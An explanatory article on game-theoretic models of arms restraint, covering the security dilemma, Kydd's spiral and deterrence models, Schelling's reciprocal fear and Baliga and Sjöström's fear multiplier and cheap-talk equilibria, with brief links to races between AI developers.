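# Trust and Hidden Information in Formal Models of Arms Restraint, and What They Predict for a Mutual AI Slowdown

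## Restraint between rivals who cannot read each other's intentions

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Formal models of arms restraint use it to describe two rivals, usually states, that must each choose between building up their forces and holding back. Both would be better off if both held back, but no court or police force can enforce a bargain between them. Economists and political scientists use the models to study when restraint can hold anyway, which depends largely on what each side knows about the other. Most of this work concerns armies and arsenals. Since 2013, and in greater volume in 2026, researchers have applied the same methods to firms and states racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI), and to whether they might slow down together.

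Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in their survey *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, trace the idea that fear alone can set rivals against each other to Thucydides. He attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Around 1950, John Herz and Herbert Butterfield gave the idea its modern form, now called the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Whether two states in that position can avoid an arms race depends on which of two simple games they are playing.

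### Two games that look alike

Suppose states A and B each decide once, simultaneously, whether to arm or hold back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A in two games. They come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), a laboratory test of how people behave in such situations. Both games are symmetric, so B's payoffs mirror A's.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
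|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| A arms alone | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| A holds back alone | −1 | −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by arming whatever B does. Arming gives A 2 instead of 1 if B holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if B arms. B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 0, when they could have had 1 each by holding back. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Better information would not solve the problem, because A could know exactly what B wants and still do better by arming. A promise would not solve it either, because each side would gain by breaking it, which game theorists call a commitment problem.

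The stag hunt swaps two of the payoffs. It is named after a story Jean-Jacques Rousseau told in 1755, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, though each can catch a less valuable hare alone. In this game, A's best reply to restraint is restraint (2 against 1), while its best reply to arming is still to arm (0 against −1). Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both equilibria. Mutual restraint can hold in a single play, with no treaty and no threat of later punishment, because a side that expects restraint from its rival gains nothing by arming. Mutual arming can also hold, because a side that expects its rival to arm does better by arming too.

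The two games differ only in whether a state that felt certain of its rival's restraint would still want to arm. If striking first brings a large military advantage, it probably would, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, based an account of arms races on the stag hunt and blamed the races partly on leaders who misunderstand their situation. But Baliga and Sjöström (2004) point out in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that if the payoffs of a stag hunt are common knowledge (each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), it is hard to see why rational governments would not settle on the outcome both prefer, perhaps after talking. To explain a race between rational governments, the political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed in 1997 that neither side knows which game it is in.

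### Types and prior beliefs

Let A have the stag-hunt payoffs, and let A be unsure about B. Perhaps B has them too. Or perhaps B has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and will arm come what may, in which case A's best course is to arm as well and take 0 instead of −1. Game theorists handle this by giving each player a type, a set of private characteristics that the other side can only guess at. A player with stag-hunt preferences is a security seeker, and one that arms whatever its rival does is an aggressive type. (Yoder and Haynes write "benign" and "hostile"; Acemoglu and Wolitzky write "normal" and "bad".)

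Two types of government are often enough, but a model can have more. Baliga and Sjöström give each government its own private cost of arming, which may include money, the other goals a leader must give up, and the prestige or domestic support that new weapons bring. Suppose that arming alone is worth 1 before costs, and that facing an armed rival unarmed means a loss of 6. A government whose cost is 0.5 will arm whatever its rival does. One whose cost is 4 would prefer that nobody armed, but will arm if it expects its rival to. In this model, aggressive types and security seekers fall on a single scale of cost, and some security seekers are much more easily frightened into arming than others.

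Before A sees B act, it has a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each type B might be. Kydd defines trust as one such probability, that B is a type that would reciprocate restraint. Trust in this sense does not depend on whether A likes B, and B's record of keeping its word matters only so far as it bears on B's motives.

An equilibrium must now specify what *every* type would do, including types that neither side actually is, because each side has to account for every type its rival might be. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each side, in which each type's action is the best available to it, given the probabilities it assigns to the rival's types and what those types would do. For example, both sides might follow the plan "security seekers hold back and aggressive types arm." Whether this is an equilibrium depends on whether a security seeker would accept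 the risk that its rival is aggressive and will arm.

### How much trust restraint takes

If A's trust in B is t, and B will hold back if it is a security seeker, then holding back gives A a payoff of 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, for an average of 3t − 1. Arming gives A 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. Holding back is at least as good as arming when 3t − 1 ≥ t, which means t must be at least 1/2.

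When A's trust is 0.7, restraint is worth 1.1 to A and arming is worth 0.7, so A holds back. When A's trust is 0.4, restraint is worth 0.2 and arming is worth 0.4, so A arms. If B is also a security seeker with a trust of 0.4, both arm and get 0, even though each would have matched the other's restraint and both would have received 2.

The threshold comes from weighing two mistakes against each other. Arming against a rival who would have held back costs A the difference between 2 and 1. Holding back against a rival who arms costs it the difference between 0 and −1. Restraint needs a trust of at least

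t* = (cost of misplaced restraint) ÷ (cost of misplaced restraint + cost of misplaced arming),

which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 1). Now let exploitation hurt more. If holding back alone brings −4, the threshold rises to 4/5; at −9 it is 9/10, and at −99 it is 99/100. A state that thinks one mistake could finish it therefore needs something close to certainty, and it may arm against a rival it believes to be almost surely peaceful.

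Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes describe them, hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must act as though the rival were hostile. By the arithmetic above, that advice is sound only if being exploited is immeasurably worse than a race, or if arming while the rival holds back is very nearly as good as mutual restraint. In all other cases, some level of trust below 1 is enough to justify restraint.

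The threshold also depends on the other payoffs. Raising the reward for arming alone from 1 to 1.5 moves the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, and raising it to 2 moves the threshold to 1. Beyond that point A is an aggressive type and will arm however much trust it has. Making mutual arming worse lowers the threshold. If mutual arming brings −0.5 instead of 0, a trust of 1/3 is enough, because arming offers less protection. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the general rule in terms of mistrust, the probability of facing an aggressive type. With mutual restraint set at 1, mutual arming at 0, the payoff from arming alone at g and the loss from exploitation at l, restraint is possible if mistrust is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). Halving Yoder and Haynes's numbers gives g = l = 1/2 and the same cutoff of one half. Both g and l depend on things like geography and military technology, so weapons that favour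 the attacker raise the trust that peace requires even when nobody's motives have changed.

Restraint requires each side's trust in the other to meet the threshold. Suppose A is quite sure that B is a security seeker, but B's trust in A is only 0.3. B will arm. A knows how little B trusts it, so it expects this and arms too, even though it trusts B's motives. B's reputation for peacefulness is of little use here because the problem is A's reputation.

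Even with ample trust on both sides, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because there is always an equilibrium in which everybody arms. Kydd, and later Yoder and Haynes, set that equilibrium aside because trusting players would be unlikely to choose it. In the laboratory, however, with payoffs that imply the same threshold of one half, pairs of security seekers who started with a trust of 2/3 reached mutual restraint in the last round of a two-round game at most 54% of the time. Nearly all the subjects were undergraduates, and governments may reason better. Still, it seems safer to treat the threshold as the minimum trust needed for restraint than as a guarantee of it.

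### How one report can undo trust

A uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about B as evidence arrives. It estimates how likely the new evidence would be if B were a security seeker and how likely if B were aggressive, then weights each estimate by the probability it had already assigned to that type.

In one version of the game, B moves first and A replies. B holds back if it is a security seeker and arms if it is aggressive. A's intelligence service never misses a real build-up, but one time in ten it mistakes restraint for a build-up. A starts with a trust of 0.8, so out of 100 rivals like B, it expects 80 to be security seekers and 20 to be aggressive. Eight of the security seekers and all 20 of the aggressive rivals will appear to be arming. Only 8 of those 28 are security seekers, so a report of a build-up lowers A's trust to 8/28, or about 0.29. This single report takes A's trust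 from well above the threshold to well below it, and A arms in reply.

A report of restraint would have raised A's trust to 1, since in this example only security seekers ever appear to hold back. Evidence changes A's trust only if one type is more likely to produce it than the other. If both types are equally likely to give a peaceful speech, the speech leaves trust unchanged.

### Intentions, capabilities and actions

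A had trouble in that example because it did not know what B wanted and could not see clearly what B was doing. A rival can also hide its capabilities. Models of restraint differ a good deal in which of these three things are hidden, and a remedy for one kind of secrecy may not help with another.

Intentions are the hidden element in Kydd's work, in Baliga and Sjöström's, and in the game that Yoder and Haynes tested. Patell and Guest (2026) also focus mainly on intentions in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Most models hold a player's type fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that governments change personnel and people change their aims, so even perfect knowledge of what a state wants today may not settle what it will want later. They also distinguish information problems,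 which complete knowledge of motives and capabilities would solve, from commitment problems, in which a state would still have reason to break its word. Solving a commitment problem requires changing the state's incentives or removing its ability to break its word.

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had little doubt about Nazi Germany's intentions, but they did not know how far its own bomb work had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein as saying afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. In its model, as in the earlier one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), rivals trade safety for speed, and all of them know the degree of enmity between them. Both papers compare races in which no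 side knows any capability, even its own, with races in which each side knows only its own and races in which all capabilities are public.

Hidden actions matter most where restraint depends on the threat of a response. Suppose the states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each holds back until it sees the other arm, then arms for good. If cheating is detected after one round, the cheater gets 2 once and 0 from then on, so restraint is the better choice as long as each round is at least 50% likely to be followed by another. If cheating stays hidden for five rounds, the cheater gets 2 in each of them, and the likelihood of another round must be at least about 87%. This delay, called a detection lag, is central to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where two firms develop a dangerous technology and each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. A further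 version adds doubt about intentions, since the rival may be one that never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms see everything in the basic model, but an extension hides each firm's internal capabilities until a fixed lag before deployment has passed. Because capability in that model is the sum of past effort, the lag also hides recent actions.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use slightly different categories. They use "mistrust" for uncertainty about preferences or capabilities and "misperception" for a faulty view of actions, and they add "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how far it trusts you. Something close to misunderstanding occurred in South Asia in 1999. Baliga and Sjöström quote a report from that year saying that people in India often said Pakistan understood India had no hostile designs on it, while many in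 Pakistan thought an Indian attack might put the nation's survival at risk. A government that believes its peaceful motives are obvious will find it hard to see a neighbour's new weapons as a response to its own.

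## What an arms build-up reveals: the spiral and deterrence models

American leaders took their own peacefulness for granted in 1949, when the Senate held hearings on the NATO treaty. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreeing that a nation had no cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. On that view, a Soviet objection would prove that the Soviet Union was aggressive, although a Soviet Union that feared an American attack would have objected too. How a state should interpret and respond to such behaviour depends on what it assumes about its rival.

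### Two pictures of the rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two opposed views of how states end up at war. According to the spiral model, threats and build-ups frighten a rival who wants only security, and so provoke the hostility they were meant to prevent. According to the deterrence model, concessions encourage an aggressive rival and firmness restrains it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that in both models a state misjudges its rival, adopts a policy it expects will make the rival comply, and gets a war. The mistaken policy is threats in the spiral model and concessions in the deterrence model.

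Glaser (1992) spells out the deterrence model's assumptions in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*. The table lists them beside the spiral model's.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | Security | Expansion |
| How the rival sees the defender | As a possible aggressor | As content with things as they are |
| What a concession suggests to the rival | Peaceful intentions | Weakness |
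| Whether yielding on one issue invites challenges on others | Hardly | Very much |
| Best policy | Reassure | Stand firm |

Suppose A doubles its navy. In the spiral model, B wants only security and already suspects A, so the new ships look like preparation for an attack. B builds ships of its own, and A takes them as proof that it was right to start. In the deterrence model, B wants A's colonies and knows that A wants nothing of B's, so the same ships make an attack less attractive without alarming B. The deterrence model favors build-ups so readily because it assumes that the rival already knows the defender is peaceful.

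A state may misjudge a rival by relying too heavily on the lesson of an earlier war. Many people in Britain came to see the First World War as a mistake that skilful conciliation could have avoided. According to Jervis, this disposed British leaders to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and a policy that would have suited a peaceful Germany "helped destroy Europe".

Glaser adds a rival that fits neither model, a state that is both greedy and insecure. Threats make it more insecure, and concessions may encourage its ambitions. Glaser notes that a defender facing such a state can need the same policies as one that doesn't know which model applies. The defender would like forces that can stop an attack but not launch one, if such forces exist.

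### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

The security dilemma is more severe the more one state's precautions endanger its neighbours. In Jervis's account, that danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence and on whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

The first of these affects how an arms race develops. Suppose either side can offset each dollar of the other's new forces by spending 50 cents. If A spends an extra dollar, B responds with 50 cents, A responds with 25, and the build-up dies out at a total of $2. If it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, the responses grow from $1 to $1.20 to $1.44, and no level of arms satisfies both sides. *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt 2018) reviews Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races, which also produce either a stable balance or a runaway race. The balance is stable if the burden of arming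 outweighs each side's reaction to the other.

An advantage for the attacker also rewards whoever strikes first, so even a state that seeks only security may attack in a crisis. This can happen even if leaders are mistaken about the advantage. In 1914 the continental powers thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, but they were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

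It is hard to tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the interwar disarmament talks, remarked that it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis thought this too pessimistic, since a fixed fort cannot occupy anyone's territory. His main nuclear example was submarine-based missiles, which could destroy cities in retaliation but were no use for finding the other side's submarines, so each side could add to its fleet without endangering the other's. Land-based missiles could hit cities or the other side's missiles, so counting them revealed little about their owner's plans. Even forts do not always reassure other countries. Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that Central European countries would behave differently once they saw that fortifications in the west kept France from entering Germany.

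Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Doubly dangerous; Europe before 1914 came close | A dilemma, but states may find compatible policies; most of history |
| Forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model to argue that an advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

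In the bottom row, the kind of weapon a state buys helps a rival judge its type. In the top row, security seekers and aggressive types buy the same weapons, so the rival can judge only from the fact that they are buying.

### Kydd's spiral without bias

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asked what a rational state would conclude in that position. The model has two states, each of which is either a security seeker or an aggressive type that would go to war to change the status quo. Each state knows its own motives and receives an intelligence report on the other's, which is more often right than wrong. An alarming report makes a state fearful and a reassuring one makes it trusting, so there are four types of state. Neither sees the other's report, so each has to estimate whether the other is aggressive and whether the other suspects it of being aggressive.

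After the reports arrive, the game goes as follows:

1. Both states decide at the same moment whether to attack.
2. If neither attacks, both decide at the same moment whether to build weapons, which cost money and improve the odds in a war.
3. Each sees whether the other has built, and both decide again whether to attack.

If the advantage of striking first is not too large, there is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks at the start. According to Arlt, aggressive types then build because they intend to fight, fearful security seekers build because they expect to fight an aggressor, and only trusting security seekers do not build. In the last step, aggressive types attack, fearful security seekers attack if they have seen the other side build, and trusting ones do not attack.

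A build-up therefore comes either from an aggressor or from a frightened security seeker. Let t be A's trust in B, and let f be the probability that B, if it is a security seeker, is afraid of A. Aggressive types always build, so Bayes' rule gives A's trust after it sees B build:

t′ = tf ÷ (tf + 1 − t).

If f is 1, every security seeker builds, so a build-up leaves A's trust unchanged. If f is 0, only aggressors build, so A's trust falls to zero. For values in between, a build-up rationally lowers A's trust, and the drop is larger when A has less reason to think that B is afraid.

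Suppose that three states in ten are aggressive and that reports are right four times in five. A is a security seeker. Its trust in B is 0.37 after an alarming report and 0.90 after a reassuring one. A knows that it is harmless, so it sees only a one in five chance that B's report wrongly called it aggressive, which makes f equal to 0.2. When B builds, A's trust falls from 0.37 to 0.10, or from 0.90 to 0.65. An aggressive state in A's place would see a four in five chance that B's report correctly called it aggressive, so its f would be 0.8. After a reassuring report, its trust would fall only from 0.90 to 0.88 when B builds. The peaceful state loses more trust because it has less reason to think that it caused B's build-up.

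In 64 out of 100 pairs of security seekers, both sides would receive reassuring reports. Neither side builds, and since only trusting security seekers hold back, each becomes certain that the other is a security seeker. In another 32 pairs, one side is fearful and builds while the other does not. The builder learns that its fear was misplaced, the other becomes more suspicious, and there is no war. In the remaining 4 pairs, both reports are wrong. Both sides build, each takes the other's weapons as confirmation of its fear, and both attack, although both wanted only security. They attack only if there is some advantage in striking first, because otherwise a security seeker would do better to wait.

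### When a security seeker can afford not to build

Kydd also looked for an equilibrium in which even fearful security seekers hold back. In it, building would mark a state as an aggressor, so a security seeker that built would bring on an attack from a rival that had wanted peace. Holding back leaves it worse armed if the rival really is aggressive. In simplified form, it can afford to hold back if

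(1 − t) × s ≤ c + t × W,

where s is how much the weapons would help in a war with an aggressor, c is what they cost, and W is the loss from a needless war with another security seeker. Take a fearful state with a trust of 0.37, and let s be 5 and c be 1. If W is 10, the left side is about 3.2 and the right side 4.7, so the state holds back. If W is 3, the right side is only 2.1, and it builds.

This fits Kydd's finding that states facing high costs of racing and war are especially likely to show their good intentions by not building arms. Kydd finds the same of weak states, plausibly because a build-up would do little to save them (a small s). The signal works only if aggressors do not copy it. They would copy a concession with no military importance, since it would be cheap talk, so the concession must carry a moderate risk. Later work on costly reassurance develops this condition.

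The model has only one round of building, and the two states cannot bargain over their dispute. It also has few types of state. Baliga and Sjöström point out that in such a model, security seekers have no reason to arm if aggressive types are rare enough, whereas fear can spread much further with a continuous range of types.

### Misperception or bad information

Baliga and Sjöström read Jervis's account of leaders who misunderstand their situation as a theory of irrationality. Glaser notes, however, that the account also allowed for spirals between rational states, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the spiral model's rational foundation. Usage of "spiral model" is still unsettled. A second set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term for conflicts that misperception feeds, which would exclude Kydd's model.

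The two accounts are closer than the argument over the label suggests. Acheson's remark amounts to setting f at zero, because it assumes that no innocent state could be afraid of his side. A leader who thinks this way and sees a build-up will cut trust from 0.90 to zero, although the evidence in the example supports a fall only to 0.65. Kydd shows that a spiral can start without misperception, but misperception makes it worse.

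The remedies differ, however. A leader who has misjudged f can correct the mistake by seeing the situation from the other side. Two states with wrong intelligence reports would gain much less from empathy, because each is already reasoning correctly from what it knows. They need better information, which talking may not provide. Kydd recalls that Kaiser Wilhelm II claimed to a British reporter in 1907 that Germany was building its navy against Japan, but relations with Britain got worse.

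### The hawk's model: a build-up as proof of strength

Three years later, Kydd formalized the deterrence model in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000). In this model, both states want more of the same thing, such as territory, and both know it, so motives are not in question. But one state does not know how much military spending the other can bear.

In the game, A first offers to divide the territory differently, and B can accept or refuse. Both then arm, A makes a second offer, and finally each can attack. Suppose A holds half the territory, would win a war with probability 0.6, and would lose the equivalent of 15% of the territory in fighting it. War is then worth 45% of the territory to A, less than the half it already has, so A has no credible threat. If A arms until its chance of winning is 0.8, war is worth 65% and the threat becomes credible. If B would also lose 15% in a war, it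 would get only 5% from fighting, so A can demand 95% of the territory. B can prevent this by arming until A's chance of winning is back down to 0.65, where war is worth exactly the half that A holds. Whether B does so depends on how much the weapons cost.

If each side knows what the other can afford, both can foresee how an arms race would end, so they settle at the first offer and buy only enough weapons to protect the settlement. A race requires uncertainty about what the other side can afford. Suppose A may be rich or poor, and demands more territory in either case. If B thinks A is probably rich, it gives way, and a poor A sometimes gets away with a bluff. If B is sceptical, it refuses. A rich A then arms heavily and gains territory at the second offer, while a poor A arms only to defend what it has. B learns from the spending whether A is rich or poor, and they reach a bargain without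 war.

Kydd draws two familiar criticisms of arms control from this. The first is that agreements are hardest to reach when they are most needed, in a dispute where uncertainty could lead to war. The second is that an arms race does not necessarily make war more likely, and may make it less likely by showing who is stronger. Arlt goes further, arguing that the race in this model leads to peace because of the information it supplies.

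That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. War never happens in this model, with or without uncertainty, because the states can bargain again after the weapons have revealed A's income. They can divide the territory in any proportion, and striking first brings no advantage. In the 1997 model, the states cannot bargain, striking first is an advantage, and each side is trying to guess the other's motives. A real build-up can be evidence of both strength and motives, and neither model shows how a government should separate the two.

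### Assuming the worst

In Kydd's models, states learn about each other's motives or income from their arms. Offensive realists, among them John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, doubt that great powers can learn enough about motives for it to matter. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so competition will remain the norm. Yoder and Haynes describe the reasoning as a "Goldilocks problem", in which a state's restraint tells its rival little about its motives. A frightened security seeker finds restraint too risky when it brings real danger, and an aggressor can copy safe restraint while it waits for a better moment to expand.

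Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato in *Correspondence*. The general rationalist reply is that a rational state cannot ignore behaviour that one type is more likely to show than another. Suppose aggressive types hold back 60% as often as security seekers do. Restraint is then a poor guide to intentions, but it still raises trust from 0.5 to about 0.63. Behaviour that revealed nothing would leave trust at 0.5, whereas assuming the worst would mean cutting it to zero. For this reason, Yoder and Haynes call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states. They add that a 2013 model by Acharya and Ramsay, offered in defence of offensive realism, lets states communicate only through cheap talk and so does not bear on the case for costly signals.

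Yoder and Haynes allow that offensive realism could still describe how leaders behave, if leaders discount evidence they ought to heed. Rational states could also accept a weaker version of the claim. Where being exploited would be very harmful, restraint may require a trust of 0.9. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 would take conduct by the rival that is nine times as likely from a security seeker as from an aggressor.

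## How rare aggressors can start a race, and when talk can prevent it

In Kydd's spiral, security seekers fight each other only after false reports have frightened both of them. Almost forty years earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether a much smaller danger could lead rational players to fight, with each one's fear of the other's fear turning a small chance of attack into a large one. In his example, a homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects the burglar to shoot, and either belief is a reason to shoot first.

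### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling (1980) analyzes this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, originally published in 1960. His first, counterintuitive result is that fear of the other side doesn't gradually turn a small danger of attack into a larger one. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, mutual attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has a 20% chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or error, and both know this figure. If both plan to hold back, each has an expected payoff of 0.64. A side that planned to attack instead would expect only 0.4, so both hold back and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If the figure were 80%, holding back would yield 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both would attack. Both sides switch to attacking once the figure passes 50%. Fear adds nothing to the original danger below that point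 and makes war certain above it.

Schelling did get gradual growth when he let each side's chance of attacking rise with its fear, as it might for a nervous homeowner or a government that decides by vote among people with different breaking points. His most developed case is an imperfect warning system, where officers must decide how much evidence of an attack they need before launching their own. If they require less, they are less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm, such as a seagull on the radar. When A grows more afraid, it requires less evidence. That puts B at greater risk of a mistaken attack, so B requires less too. Both would be safer if both required more, but neither can inspect the rule that the other's officers will follow in an emergency. Schelling suggests that the richer side might even pay to improve its rival's warning system.

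### A race that almost nobody wants

Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2004 that fear can also grow between rational governments without faulty radar, if each is unsure what the other wants. In their model, two governments decide once, at the same moment, whether to buy new weapons. The payoffs to A are as follows.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −d |
| A arms | μ − c | −c |

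Here c is A's cost of arming, μ is the gain from arming alone, and d is the loss from being caught unarmed. Both governments know μ, d and how arming costs vary among possible rivals, but each knows only its own cost. A government whose cost is below μ is an aggressive type, since it does better by arming even against an unarmed rival. By assumption, d is larger than any possible cost, so every other government is a security seeker.

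If A thinks that B will arm with probability p, arming brings A (1 − p)μ − c on average and holding back brings −pd. A therefore arms if

c ≤ μ + p(d − μ).

Let μ be 0.05 and d be 1.2, and let c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One government in twenty is then aggressive, and the other nineteen would rather nobody armed. A can reason like this:

1. Aggressive types will arm whatever happens, so p is at least 0.05.
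2. At that risk, any government with a cost below 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.15, or about 0.11, will also arm. So p is at least 0.11.
3. That raises the threshold to 0.17, and further steps raise it to 0.25, 0.34, 0.44, 0.55, 0.69 and 0.84. The ninth round after the start takes it past 1.

No government has a cost above 1, so they all arm. The rounds are steps in reasoning rather than periods of time, since each government decides only once. A government with a cost of 0.9 arms even though it doesn't want weapons and 95% of its possible rivals don't want them either. If aggressive types are rarer, the reasoning takes more rounds, but every government still arms. When μ is 0.001, meaning that one government in a thousand is aggressive, the threshold passes 1 in the twenty-ninth round.

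The share of governments that arm depends heavily on d, the harm from being caught unarmed. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) also allows for governments so averse to arming that they would rather be caught unarmed. If μ stays at 0.05 and d falls to 0.9, governments with costs above 0.9 never arm. The threshold now rises through 0.09, 0.13 and 0.16 and settles at one third. That is still almost seven times the share of aggressive types, but two governments in three do not arm. The share that arms rises to half when d is 0.95, five in six when it is 0.99, and all governments when it is 1.

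### The multiplier condition

For the 2004 model, Baliga and Sjöström worked out exactly when fear spreads to everyone. Let F(c) be the share of governments with a cost of c or less. The multiplier condition is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

Consider a government with cost c that expects all those with lower costs to arm. The left side is its expected loss from holding back, and the right side is its cost of arming. If the left side is at least as large for every government, each has reason to arm once those with lower costs do, so arming spreads to all of them. Universal arming is then the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, however small μ is. If the condition fails at some cost, there is also an equilibrium with some restraint, provided μ is small enough.

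In the first example F(c) is simply c, and 1.2c is always at least as large as c, so the condition holds. Now suppose low costs are rarer, with F(c) equal to c². Only 1% of governments have a cost below 0.1, and 25% have a cost below 0.5. With μ at 0.05 and d at 1.2 as before, one government in 400 is aggressive. Fear can now raise the threshold only from 0.05 to about 0.053, so more than 99.7% of governments can hold back. With evenly spread costs, by contrast, one aggressive government in a thousand was enough to make everyone arm. The number of aggressive governments therefore matters less than the number that are only slightly more reluctant to arm.

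This is why Kydd's model, with its two kinds of motive, shows no such spread. Suppose every security seeker has an arming cost of 0.5. By the rule above, it arms only if its rival is at least 39% likely to arm. A 5% share of aggressive types is too small to make any security seeker arm, so the chain never starts. The same goes for Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which also has two types. These models are more realistic if governments really fall into two groups, but the cost of arming depends on so many things that it seems more likely to vary by degrees.

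For fear to spread, each side must also be quite unsure about the other. If A is almost certain that B's cost is close to 0.5, the multiplier condition fails. Fear also can't spread to everyone if either side's cost is public knowledge. In the first example, suppose everybody knows that B's cost is above 0.11. B can tolerate a 5% chance that A is aggressive, so B can hold back, and then every A that isn't aggressive can too. One government could therefore prevent the spread by making its reluctance plain, but an aggressive government would also want to look reluctant.

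### Why talk can work

Suppose each government can send the other a free, non-binding message before deciding whether to arm. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and there is good reason to expect it to achieve nothing. Every government, whatever its own plans, would prefer its rival not to arm, so all of them should send the most soothing message, which then carries no information. Baliga and Sjöström cite Robert Aumann, who made this argument about stag hunts in 1990. They also prove that the most obvious kind of honesty fails, because an arms race is certain if governments with low arming costs admit to being tough and the rest say they are peaceful.

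They found an equilibrium that does work, and it is a strange one. Governments divide into three groups by their cost of arming. The toughest, who include all the aggressive types, say "Dove". The mildest also say "Dove". Those in the middle say "Hawk". What happens next depends on both messages:

- If both say "Hawk", neither arms.
- If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm.
- If both say "Dove", the mildest hold back and the toughest arm.

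Two hawkish messages lead to restraint because no aggressive type ever sends one. The pattern is an equilibrium only if each group prefers its own message. With μ at 0.05, d at 1.2 and evenly spread costs, the paper's conditions put the dividing lines between groups at about 0.21 and 0.36. The table shows the average payoff to one government from each group under three strategies.

| Cost of arming | Say "Dove", then arm | Say "Hawk", then match the rival | Say "Dove", then arm only if the rival said "Hawk" |
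|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (toughest) | **−0.07** | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 (middle) | −0.27 | **−0.25** | −0.30 |
| 0.8 (mildest) | −0.77 | −0.68 | **−0.37** |

The toughest government intends to arm anyway and wants its rival unarmed, so it pretends to be peaceful. The mildest wants above all to avoid arming, and will take the risk that a rival that says "Dove" is lying. The middle government mainly wants to match its rival. By saying "Hawk" it provokes more rivals into arming, but it always knows what the rival will do. All three do better than they would without talk, when each would arm and bear the full cost.

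Talk prevents the universal race because the middle group, governments with costs between 0.21 and 0.36, has identified itself by saying "Hawk". After two dovish messages, A knows that B is either one of the toughest or one of the mildest, and puts the chance of the toughest at about 25%. At that risk, a government with a cost below about 0.33 would arm. But the only governments with costs that low that haven't said "Hawk" are the toughest, so no others will arm out of fear and the mildest can hold back.

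Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of mutual restraint comes as close to certainty as you like if aggressive types are rare enough. They do have to be very rare. The same conditions give these results when costs are evenly spread and d is 1.2:

| Share of aggressive types | Chance that neither side arms, without talk | Chance that neither side arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 43% |
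| 0.1% | 0 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 95% |

Some exploitation is unavoidable because an aggressive government will never reveal itself. Any equilibrium in which a race is not certain must therefore let it sometimes arm alone against a peaceful rival. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear and arm. In another, messages are informative, but the chance of restraint comes to only about one half as aggressive types become very rare. The good equilibrium also requires both governments to understand that two threats mean peace and that a threat answered with a friendly message means a race. They would probably need a good deal of experience to reach that shared understanding.

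### Doves and hawks in history

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three strategies with naval diplomacy between Britain and Germany. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, in which neither country would build battleships. They read Britain as a sincere dove that would arm only if Germany did not seem dovish too. Germany took a hawkish line and both countries built battleships, as the model predicts when a mild government faces one from the middle group.

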